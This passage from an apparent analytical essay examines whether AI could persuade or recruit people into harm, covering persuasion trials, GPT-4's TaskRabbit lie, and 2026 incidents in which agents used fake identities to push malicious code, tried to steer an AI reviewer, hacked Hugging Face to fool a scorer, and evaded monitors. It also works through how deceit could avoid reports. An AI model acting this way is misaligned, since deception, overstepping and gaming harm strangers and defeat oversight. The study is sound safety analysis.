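| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
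|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards but were still 4.1 points behind.

The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

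This result is not very reassuring in practice, since an AI trying to recruit people would have no reason to type slowly. But it suggests that the AI did better because it wrote more, and text chat favors a fast writer. The experiments did not test speech or face-to-face meetings, and the persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. People might give more weight to a warning from a sister or a colleague than to any number of facts from a stranger.

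Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fading would not matter if an AI needed someone's help for only one afternoon, but if it needed people's help for several years, it would have to keep persuading them.

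### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether AI could change the minds of 2,044 people who believed conspiracy theories. This looks like a harder test, because such people are often thought to be immune to evidence. Some discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and others talked to it about something unrelated. Discussing the theory lowered belief in it by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

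Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed a model to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects. No group had a neutral conversation, but earlier work had found that such conversations changed belief very little.

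One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for this, and by the end of the conversation the participant was 99 per cent confident and wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. Such large changes were unusual. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of the people the AI tried to convince of a conspiracy theory changed their confidence by 40 points or more.

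The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. When another conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started, and the participant who had reached 99 per cent dropped to 10. An AI that recruited people with false arguments would therefore have to keep them away from any person or AI that could correct those arguments.

Developers can make this kind of misuse harder. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but barely changed how effectively it argued against them. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead. These protections help against people who misuse AI, but they depend on a preference for accuracy that a misaligned superintelligence might not have.

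### Persuasion that nobody asked for

People in these trials had agreed to have a conversation, and most talked almost entirely about the topic at issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to influence people during everyday use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot made no attempt to persuade them.

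They then divided the voters into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

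If the policy had been on a ballot, the eight weeks of covert persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the single conversation by 21. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive measure of opinion showed a slight effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. Four in ten people in its group never saw it mention basic income, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage conversations about it. Passing remarks also seem to be a weak form of persuasion, because even among people who did see an argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

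The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. They therefore looked separately at people who had a conversation suited to the topic in the day before the final survey. The covert chatbot's effect was larger for these people, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it. People had a far stronger impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade them after the open conversation. So an AI may have to choose between persuading people strongly and persuading them secretly.

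This is good evidence against the fear that everyday assistants could quietly convert millions of people to a cause. It is weaker evidence about recruitment, because an AI recruiter doesn't need to wait for a subject to come up. It can write to strangers under a false name and give them a plausible reason to talk.

### From opinions to acts

An AI recruiting people would need them to act, and how much it changes their opinions is a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14,779 adults in the UK. An AI tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition with their name and email address, while others had a neutral conversation. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

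The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Supplying facts, the best way to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, although it still worked. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mainly got people to act on views they already held. An open appeal for help with human extinction would therefore have almost no supporters to mobilise, but a false appeal for flood victims would have many.

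The contest with expert persuaders included a test with real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders in this test were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with a neutral conversation, while the AI increased it by 21.3p. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on donations.

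In one of the conspiracy experiments, AI models also changed what people believed more than what they were willing to post. The 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When arguing for a theory, three of the four models raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. The share of people willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 percentage points with each of these three models, and none of these increases was statistically clear. Many people seem to be more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe, and committing a crime requires much more commitment than writing a post.

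#### Requests that look harmless

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested the kind of trust that a recruiter might exploit. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, without knowing that either was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of them (about ten people) and the human 18 per cent (about four).

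The study had so few participants that the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The two partners also recommended different apps, and some people may have found the AI's productivity app more useful than the human's puzzle game. Still, after a week of friendly messages, nearly half the participants installed an app at a stranger's request, which can be a serious mistake even though it doesn't feel like one.

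#### Dishonest advice and orders to cause pain

In *Corrupted by Algorithms*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI-written advice could make people more dishonest. They had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the number. Those later selected for payment received 50p for each point they reported. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice averaged 3.98, so some of them probably lied. Those who first read AI-written advice that encouraged lying averaged 4.59.

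Advice to lie had a similar effect when people wrote it, and knowing whether an AI had written it made no difference. Advice to be honest did not make people more honest. The AI was GPT-J, which is weak by current standards, so encouraging a little cheating did not require a very persuasive writer. But lying had no visible victim, and it earned people only about 30p more on average, even if they were paid.

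A few researchers have tested whether people obey robots, using versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments from the 1960s. Milgram's volunteers obeyed orders to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used a milder procedure, in which 20 people took orders from a robot and 20 from a professor. Obedience was very high in both groups, at around 90 per cent according to Science in Poland.

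IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reported an older experiment with a different result, in which 46 per cent of people obeyed a small robot that told them to continue a task they wanted to avoid, while 86 per cent obeyed a human in a lab coat. The researchers noted that people may treat a human as the real authority behind the robot.

Both experiments have this problem. Someone who gives a shock in a university laboratory may trust that the university would not let anyone come to harm, whoever gives the order. A message from an unknown sender provides no such reassurance. The results suggest that a mechanical voice doesn't stop people from obeying, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI could get people to obey without an institution behind it.

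No published trial appears to have tested whether an AI can persuade people to do something they believe will kill someone, or to risk prison or a large part of their savings. Researchers could not ethically run such a trial for real. The existing experiments involved signatures, small sums of money, a harmless app and staged shocks, and none used threats.

### Why an average says little about one person

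When average opinion changes by 10 points, everyone may have moved by 10 points without anyone becoming willing to act. A few people may also have moved much further than the rest, as in the conspiracy experiments. In either case, the change does not mean that one person in ten will do whatever the AI wants.

An invented example shows how a small average change can matter in a large population but hardly matter for one person. Suppose willingness to commit some grave act follows a bell curve, and only people more than four standard deviations above the average would do it. (The standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) About 1 person in 32,000 would then commit the act.

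If a conversation raised everyone's willingness by 0.36 standard deviations, as much as the open conversation about basic income moved opinion, the share would rise to about 1 in 7,300. There would be more than four times as many potential killers, but the chance that any one person chosen in advance would agree would still be about 0.014 per cent.

The real effect could be much smaller. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, whereas most people's refusal to kill is among their firmest commitments. The calculation also depends on willingness being a single quantity that argument can raise, which nobody has shown.

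The plan is therefore much easier to carry out if almost anyone can help, because the system can keep looking until someone agrees. If only the head of one laboratory can provide what it needs, the system has to persuade, deceive or threaten that person.

#### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known attempts to test persuasion on a single chosen person are games that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. He played an AI locked inside a computer, and the other player was a gatekeeper who could release it. They talked by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win just by refusing. Yudkowsky says he persuaded the first three gatekeepers to let him out, failed with the next two and then stopped.

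Yudkowsky was responding to people who were certain that no argument could make them release a dangerous AI. The games are a reasonable answer to them, since some confident players did agree to release the AI. They are weak evidence for anything more, because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers were persuaded by a powerful argument or by something that would work only in a game.

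The gatekeepers were volunteers who found the question interesting and knew that the AI was imaginary. Letting it out might cost them some money, but it would not hurt anyone. The persuader was a human, and five games with no comparison group can't provide a success rate. The games are mainly of historical interest, because they date from a time when many people expected developers to keep a powerful AI disconnected from the world. Developers now routinely connect their systems to the internet, so there is often no gatekeeper to persuade.

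### Recruits and reports

An AI that didn't need any particular person's help might search among millions of people for the few who would agree, but many of those who refused would tell someone. The rates in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose an AI openly asks 10 million strangers to help with something terrible. If 1 in 100,000 complied and 1 in 1,000 reported the approach to the police, an employer or a journalist, the AI would get 100 recruits and 10,000 reports.

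The reports also start much sooner. On average, the first comes after about 1,000 messages and the first recruit after about 100,000. If c is the chance that a person complies and r the chance that they report the approach, the chance of finding a recruit before anyone reports it is

c / (c + r) = 0.00001 / 0.00101 ≈ 0.01

The AI therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a recruit before someone reports it. The police might dismiss one report as a prank, but thousands of similar reports would be much harder to ignore. Some of the 100 recruits would also be fantasists, undercover officers or people without the necessary skills.

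The AI could do better by choosing whom to approach. If it could find people who were 100 times more likely to comply and no more likely to report it, 100 recruits would come with only 100 reports. The trials provide little evidence that such precise selection is possible. Costello and colleagues looked for the people whose beliefs were easiest to change. The gap between arguing for a theory and arguing against it was about 39 points in the most movable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least movable, a ratio of roughly two to one. People could differ much more in their willingness to commit violence, but their past might reveal that better than their trust in chatbots would.

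Deceit avoids much of the problem. Suppose the AI offers people a small fee to receive a parcel and forward it, and that 1 in 10 agrees and 1 in 100,000 finds the request strange enough to report.

| | Open request for a grave act | Request that looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| People who comply | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| People who report it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| People contacted to get 100 helpers | 10 million | 1,000 |
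| Reports to expect | 10,000 | 0.01 |

In the second case, there is about a 1 per cent chance of at least one report by the time the AI has 100 helpers. The AI doesn't have to change anyone's values, so it hardly matters that persuasion is weak on moral questions. It only needs people who are willing to do a small favour or a paid job, and the petition and app experiments suggest that this willingness is common.

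Deceiving helpers also has drawbacks. A helper who doesn't know a task's real purpose can't solve unexpected problems that depend on knowing it. Some tasks are hard to disguise, particularly from experts who would recognise a dangerous order or from suppliers who have to check their customers.

A plan with many parts also gives people many chances to notice something odd. If each task has an independent 1 per cent chance of making someone suspicious, the chance that at least one task does so is about 10 per cent for ten tasks, 63 per cent for 100 and almost 100 per cent for 1,000. A suspicious person might still see only a strange parcel and not the plan behind it. Deceit makes it much easier to find helpers, but it is hard to divide a lethal plan into tasks that all look innocent to the people doing them.

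## Incidents in which AI systems used or tried to use people

People in the persuasion trials had agreed to take part, and researchers had chosen what the AI would ask of them. AI systems have also deceived, hired or pressured people outside such trials, usually to finish a task someone had given them. These incidents are few and hard to compare. In the most serious ones, nobody had planned the encounter.

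### A worker hired to solve a puzzle

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before the model's release, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether it could gather resources and copy itself. During the test, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which the researchers had told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

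GPT-4 acted less independently than this story suggests. The researchers had pointed it to TaskRabbit, and one of them operated the website for it because it had no browser. They concluded that it was ineffective at copying itself or gathering resources on its own. But GPT-4 produced the lie itself, and that was enough to get the worker to act for it without realising.

AI agents can now hire people more directly. RentAHuman, a website that a software engineer launched in February 2026, lets them book people for errands and other physical jobs. A Wired reporter who signed up found that the agents' jobs mainly involved promoting AI start-ups. Also in 2026, the company Andon Labs put an AI called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where it advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. These ventures show that an AI can find and instruct paid workers, but they are weak evidence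 that it could do so secretly, because human owners supplied the money and had no reason to hide. An AI that needed secrecy would probably do better on an ordinary site for odd jobs, where workers assume that the customer is a person.

An AI agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. One of the library's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, which Anthropic described as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. This happened outside any test, but the agent did nothing worse than try to embarrass him. In July 2026, another AI agent went much further against the maintainer of a different project.

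### Invented supporters at a software project

The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent in 10 of those runs acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

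In the most serious case, Mythos 5 first tried to reach the flag by permitted means and failed. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), it then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched there for software it believed the machine downloaded, chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, and proposed a change that contained malicious code.

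The change needed a person's approval, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

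The warning came from Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how the agent used a second false account to discredit him. The maintainer refused the change anyway. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped every run within about an hour. The institute has found no evidence that the agents caused real-world harm.

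Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it used false identities to try to get something that only a person could give, much as Yudkowsky's imagined system gets someone to mix the vials. It made its request in public, on a site where strangers routinely check one another's code, and someone exposed it before anyone helped.

People have succeeded with the same method by taking longer than the agent in the UK test, which had a few days at most. In 2024 a programmer discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a small program that many computer systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had put it there after more than two years of useful work on the project. Meanwhile, accounts that were probably fake had complained that the project's overworked maintainer was too slow and should accept more help.

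#### Conditions and caveats

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Members of the public could not have used the models in this configuration.

Some tasks were also faulty because a mistake in the instructions put the intended route to the flag off limits, so an agent could believe that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, since agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

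UK AISI cautioned that it had seen a few events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. It attributed the behaviour to persistence at the assigned task and saw the deception as a by-product. In August it was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, because the agent had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

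### Telling the model that its target was real

If Mythos 5 really believed the maintainer was fictional, its behaviour was more like a dangerous mistake than a sign that it was willing to hurt people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it did, for the institute, by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access.

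On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then had the model continue from the edited summary.

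Even with all 16 additions about who would be hurt, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, though preparing an attack also counted as continuing. The researchers then added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK". This stopped the model in most runs, but it still attacked in 3 of 25. Grok 4 had likewise needed a very emphatic instruction in Palisade's shutdown test.

The researchers also interrupted the model to ask whether an attack would harm a real person. Once the summary contained about four of the additions, the model usually answered yes, but it attacked when it returned to the task with the same information. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their behaviour, though for some of them the gap nearly vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

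Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often bad. It noted that he used an AI coding assistant, as many programmers do, and inferred that he was an AI himself. It took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, but the date was correct. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that he was not real, whereas honest confusion would presumably have produced some mistakes in the other direction. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish the task shapes what the model accepts as true.

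This explanation has two weaknesses. The replay was a simulation, so a model that suspected it was in one was right, whatever it thought of the coding assistant. The researchers also relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. But the first weakness does not apply to what happened in July, when the maintainer was real and the agent had plenty of evidence of that.

#### Anthropic's account

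Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs, and called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In six of the eight less serious runs, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test. In five of the eight, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions that would steer the reviewer.

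Anthropic found four incidents in its own testing in which Claude models attacked outside systems after being told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. In one of them, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew the claim about Claude's beliefs, writing that it should not have been so confident based on Claude's own statements.

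Anthropic changed its mind after several findings. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence but were not given the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Even so, Mythos 5 stopped in this case when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four incidents, and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The agent in the UK test did try to hide its conduct, though apparently to get its code accepted rather than to protect a longer-term plan.

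### The attack on Hugging Face

In the same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They worked mainly through other agents, so the incident is less relevant to AI systems deceiving people, but more relevant to how a large group of AI systems can come to act together.

METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on these discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared software store. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages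 and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records of earlier runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that understanding the scorer was a more important motive than stealing answers, since many agents were already sure their tasks had no legitimate solution.

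One agent coordinated much of the work and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for agents that were running out of time on their own tasks and persuaded them, sometimes with considerable pressure, to try risky experiments for the group's benefit. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly took part. They recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that judged it malicious and declined.

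People who receive an approach like that sometimes go to the police. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that hundreds of agents took part in the hack without OpenAI's knowledge. An AI system that can pass work to other AI systems needs fewer human intermediaries, which lowers the risk that one of them will expose it. This helps only with work that computers can do, so the agents could not have used their message board to get a physical task done, such as moving a parcel.

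The investigators reported nothing to suggest that the agents wanted to hurt people. Even when the agents tampered with their own records, their written reasoning was always about deceiving the scorer, not humans. The investigation covered only part of the episode, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. The investigators stated that OpenAI had made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions.

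### A program told to destroy humanity

The one widely reported AI agent with the goal of human extinction got that goal from a person. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT using Auto-GPT, free software that let one of OpenAI's models work towards a goal in repeated steps. The user's list of goals began with destroying humanity and also included controlling people through manipulation.

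ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, read about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted about it on Twitter. It tried to get help from a second AI agent, which refused because the request was violent. It attracted followers on Twitter, but there is no sign that anyone helped it.

The episode was a stunt, and a model from 2023 is a poor guide to what later ones could do. But it shows that one person can give an AI a murderous goal by typing a short list. In that case, the program's incompetence and the second agent's refusal protected people. With a far more capable system, safety would depend on whether the system refused such a goal and whether people could remove that refusal, as UK AISI was able to switch off the filters on the models it tested.

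### Conversations before acts of violence

Chatbots have also talked with people who went on to kill or tried to. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told an officer he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot girlfriend he had created in the app Replika. When he told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered, "That's very wise."

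Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. The messages were part of the evidence, so there is no dispute that the chatbot encouraged the planned killing. The court also heard that he was lonely and mentally ill, and that he had applied for police and army jobs to get close to the royal family. The judge found that his homicidal thoughts began before he became psychotic. He might therefore have acted even without the chatbot.

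ChatGPT's role in the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg in Connecticut in August 2025 is much less settled. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed with some of his suspicions that people were plotting against him. In a lawsuit filed that December, Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions, turned them against his mother and so contributed to her death.

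Neither chatbot was carrying out a plan. Both seem to have agreed with a disturbed person because they tended to agree with their users. This is worrying in itself, and it suggests that an AI that did want someone dead might find a few people it could push towards violence. But so many people use chatbots that some killers would have talked to one beforehand even if the conversations had no effect, and two cases with no comparison group cannot show how large any effect was. Violent and delusional people are also unreliable helpers, as Chail was when he walked up to a police officer and announced what he was there to do.

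### From a few incidents to other systems

Planned experiments had missed the kind of failure seen in the July incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the rules. Researchers can test only the situations that somebody thinks of, so they may miss accidents that combine several unforeseen ones.

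Accidents are much less useful for estimating rates. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that challenge could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records, mostly from testing and training, and found only its four incidents, which involved seven runs. That is about one run in 69 million, but most of those models had no chance to attack anyone, so the figure is no better a guide to what an agent would do if it had the chance. Nobody has counted how often deceiving a stranger would help an agent in ordinary use.

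Intent is even harder to establish. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task, but noted that its motivation was difficult to analyse. If a model wanted something else and hid it well, its record could look much the same. Trying to complete the task is the simpler explanation and fits the evidence better, because the agents in both July incidents kept returning to the flag or the score. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had other uses for access to Hugging Face's computers. The behaviour also fits a modest form of instrumental convergence, since the agents sought accounts, access and allies to finish an exercise. The incidents show that a system can treat a person as an obstacle or a tool without having any aims for humanity as a whole.

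It is unclear whether more capable systems would behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises, each beginning with notes on earlier failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it wrote down when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
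|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |

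OpenAI's models became more likely to attack with each release. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it predicted that it would fail, so its score of zero is not very reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, and the company suggests that better training may be part of the reason. UK AISI accepts that this is possible but cannot rule out that the newer models behaved better because they suspected a test. They were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. If training explains the improvement, developers can correct the behaviour seen in July even as models grow more capable. But the newer models might still behave as Mythos 5 did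 when they meet a real maintainer if they have only become better at spotting tests.

A more capable agent could also do better at what Mythos 5 did badly. It could write malicious code that a student would not recognise, or spend two years earning a maintainer's trust. UK AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Defenders can use AI as well, with mixed results so far. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its own incidents, those that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor, too, accepted the model's written claims that it was in a simulation.

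## Historical cases of people recruited into killing

Nobody has documented a case of an AI organising a killing by other people. People have done so many times, and their plots show what such a plan needs and where it tends to fail. A Japanese sect persuaded its followers to kill, North Korean agents apparently tricked two strangers into it, and the Soviet state divided the making of biological weapons among tens of thousands of employees.

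### A sect that tried to hasten the apocalypse

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. On 20 March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the city's subway. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) report in *Aum Shinrikyo* that 13 people died and about 6,000 needed hospital treatment. Their study draws on interviews with former leaders of the group, several of them on death row.

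Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that few violent movements have. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. Its leaders included a doctor, a virologist and a chemist. The founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could prevent an apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

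The leaders came to murder gradually. In 1988 a member accidentally drowned during training, and Asahara's circle secretly burned the body because the group was seeking legal recognition as a religion. A few months later they strangled the dead man's friend, who knew about the cover-up and wanted to leave. In November 1989 they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara taught that killing a person with bad karma could save that person from a worse rebirth.

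One participant later told a court that Asahara always sent several people to commit a crime. They watched one another, and each assumed that somebody else would object if it was wrong. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the doctor, became depressed after helping to kill the lawyer's family. Asahara had him shut in a tiny cell for a month while videos of sermons played day and night, and Nakagawa told his interviewers that this had built up his trust in Asahara. Another distressed killer recovered after Asahara hugged him. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that any of the leaders hesitated when they moved from killing particular enemies to killing strangers at random.

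No chatbot experiment has come near persuasion on this scale. But it took years, and it relied on cutting people off from their families, locking them up and killing those who tried to leave. An AI that could only send messages would need people to do these things for it. Even in Aum, only about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, and Bleek thinks that ordinary members often helped without knowing it. Asahara had also promised his followers that they would survive. An AI that made its recruits the same promise would have to hide from them that they would die too.

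#### Why Aum did not kill more people

Aum's biological weapons programme apparently harmed nobody. Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the failure to how the leaders kept the programme secret. Instead of recruiting experts openly, they chose from people they already trusted. They put the virologist in charge of work on bacteria, though he had little practical experience of handling them. He owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and fundraising, and his rank kept the programme going after repeated failures. The chemist had more relevant skill but little authority, and his superiors overruled him.

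Secrecy also made it hard to learn from mistakes. When an attack failed, the leaders blamed different parts of the work, and they could not easily ask an outsider who was right. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary of the study, adds that the leaders often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

Aum's members were less loyal than they seemed. Aum spent about $7 million on the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Asahara won only 1,783 votes. Many members who had left the compound to campaign went back to their old lives. One of the men who had killed the lawyer's family ran off with $1.5 million, then demanded part of the money in return for his silence.

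The police were slow to act and barely investigated Aum even after an Aum badge was found in the murdered lawyer's home. Still, their occasional visits led the group to dismantle equipment, and the threat of a raid led it to attack the subway before it was ready. A better-prepared attack would have killed far more people. Danzig and colleagues find little reassurance in the group's failures, because it kept trying for years and eventually found a way to kill. They compare society's position to Russian roulette, in which most of the eccentric groups that think about such weapons are empty chambers.

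### A killing disguised as a prank

Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died on 13 February 2017 after two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said North Korean agents had told them they were playing a prank for a reality television show (Jung, 2019, *Kim Jong-nam murder suspect freed after charges dropped*). Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia on the day of the attack (Euronews, 2019).

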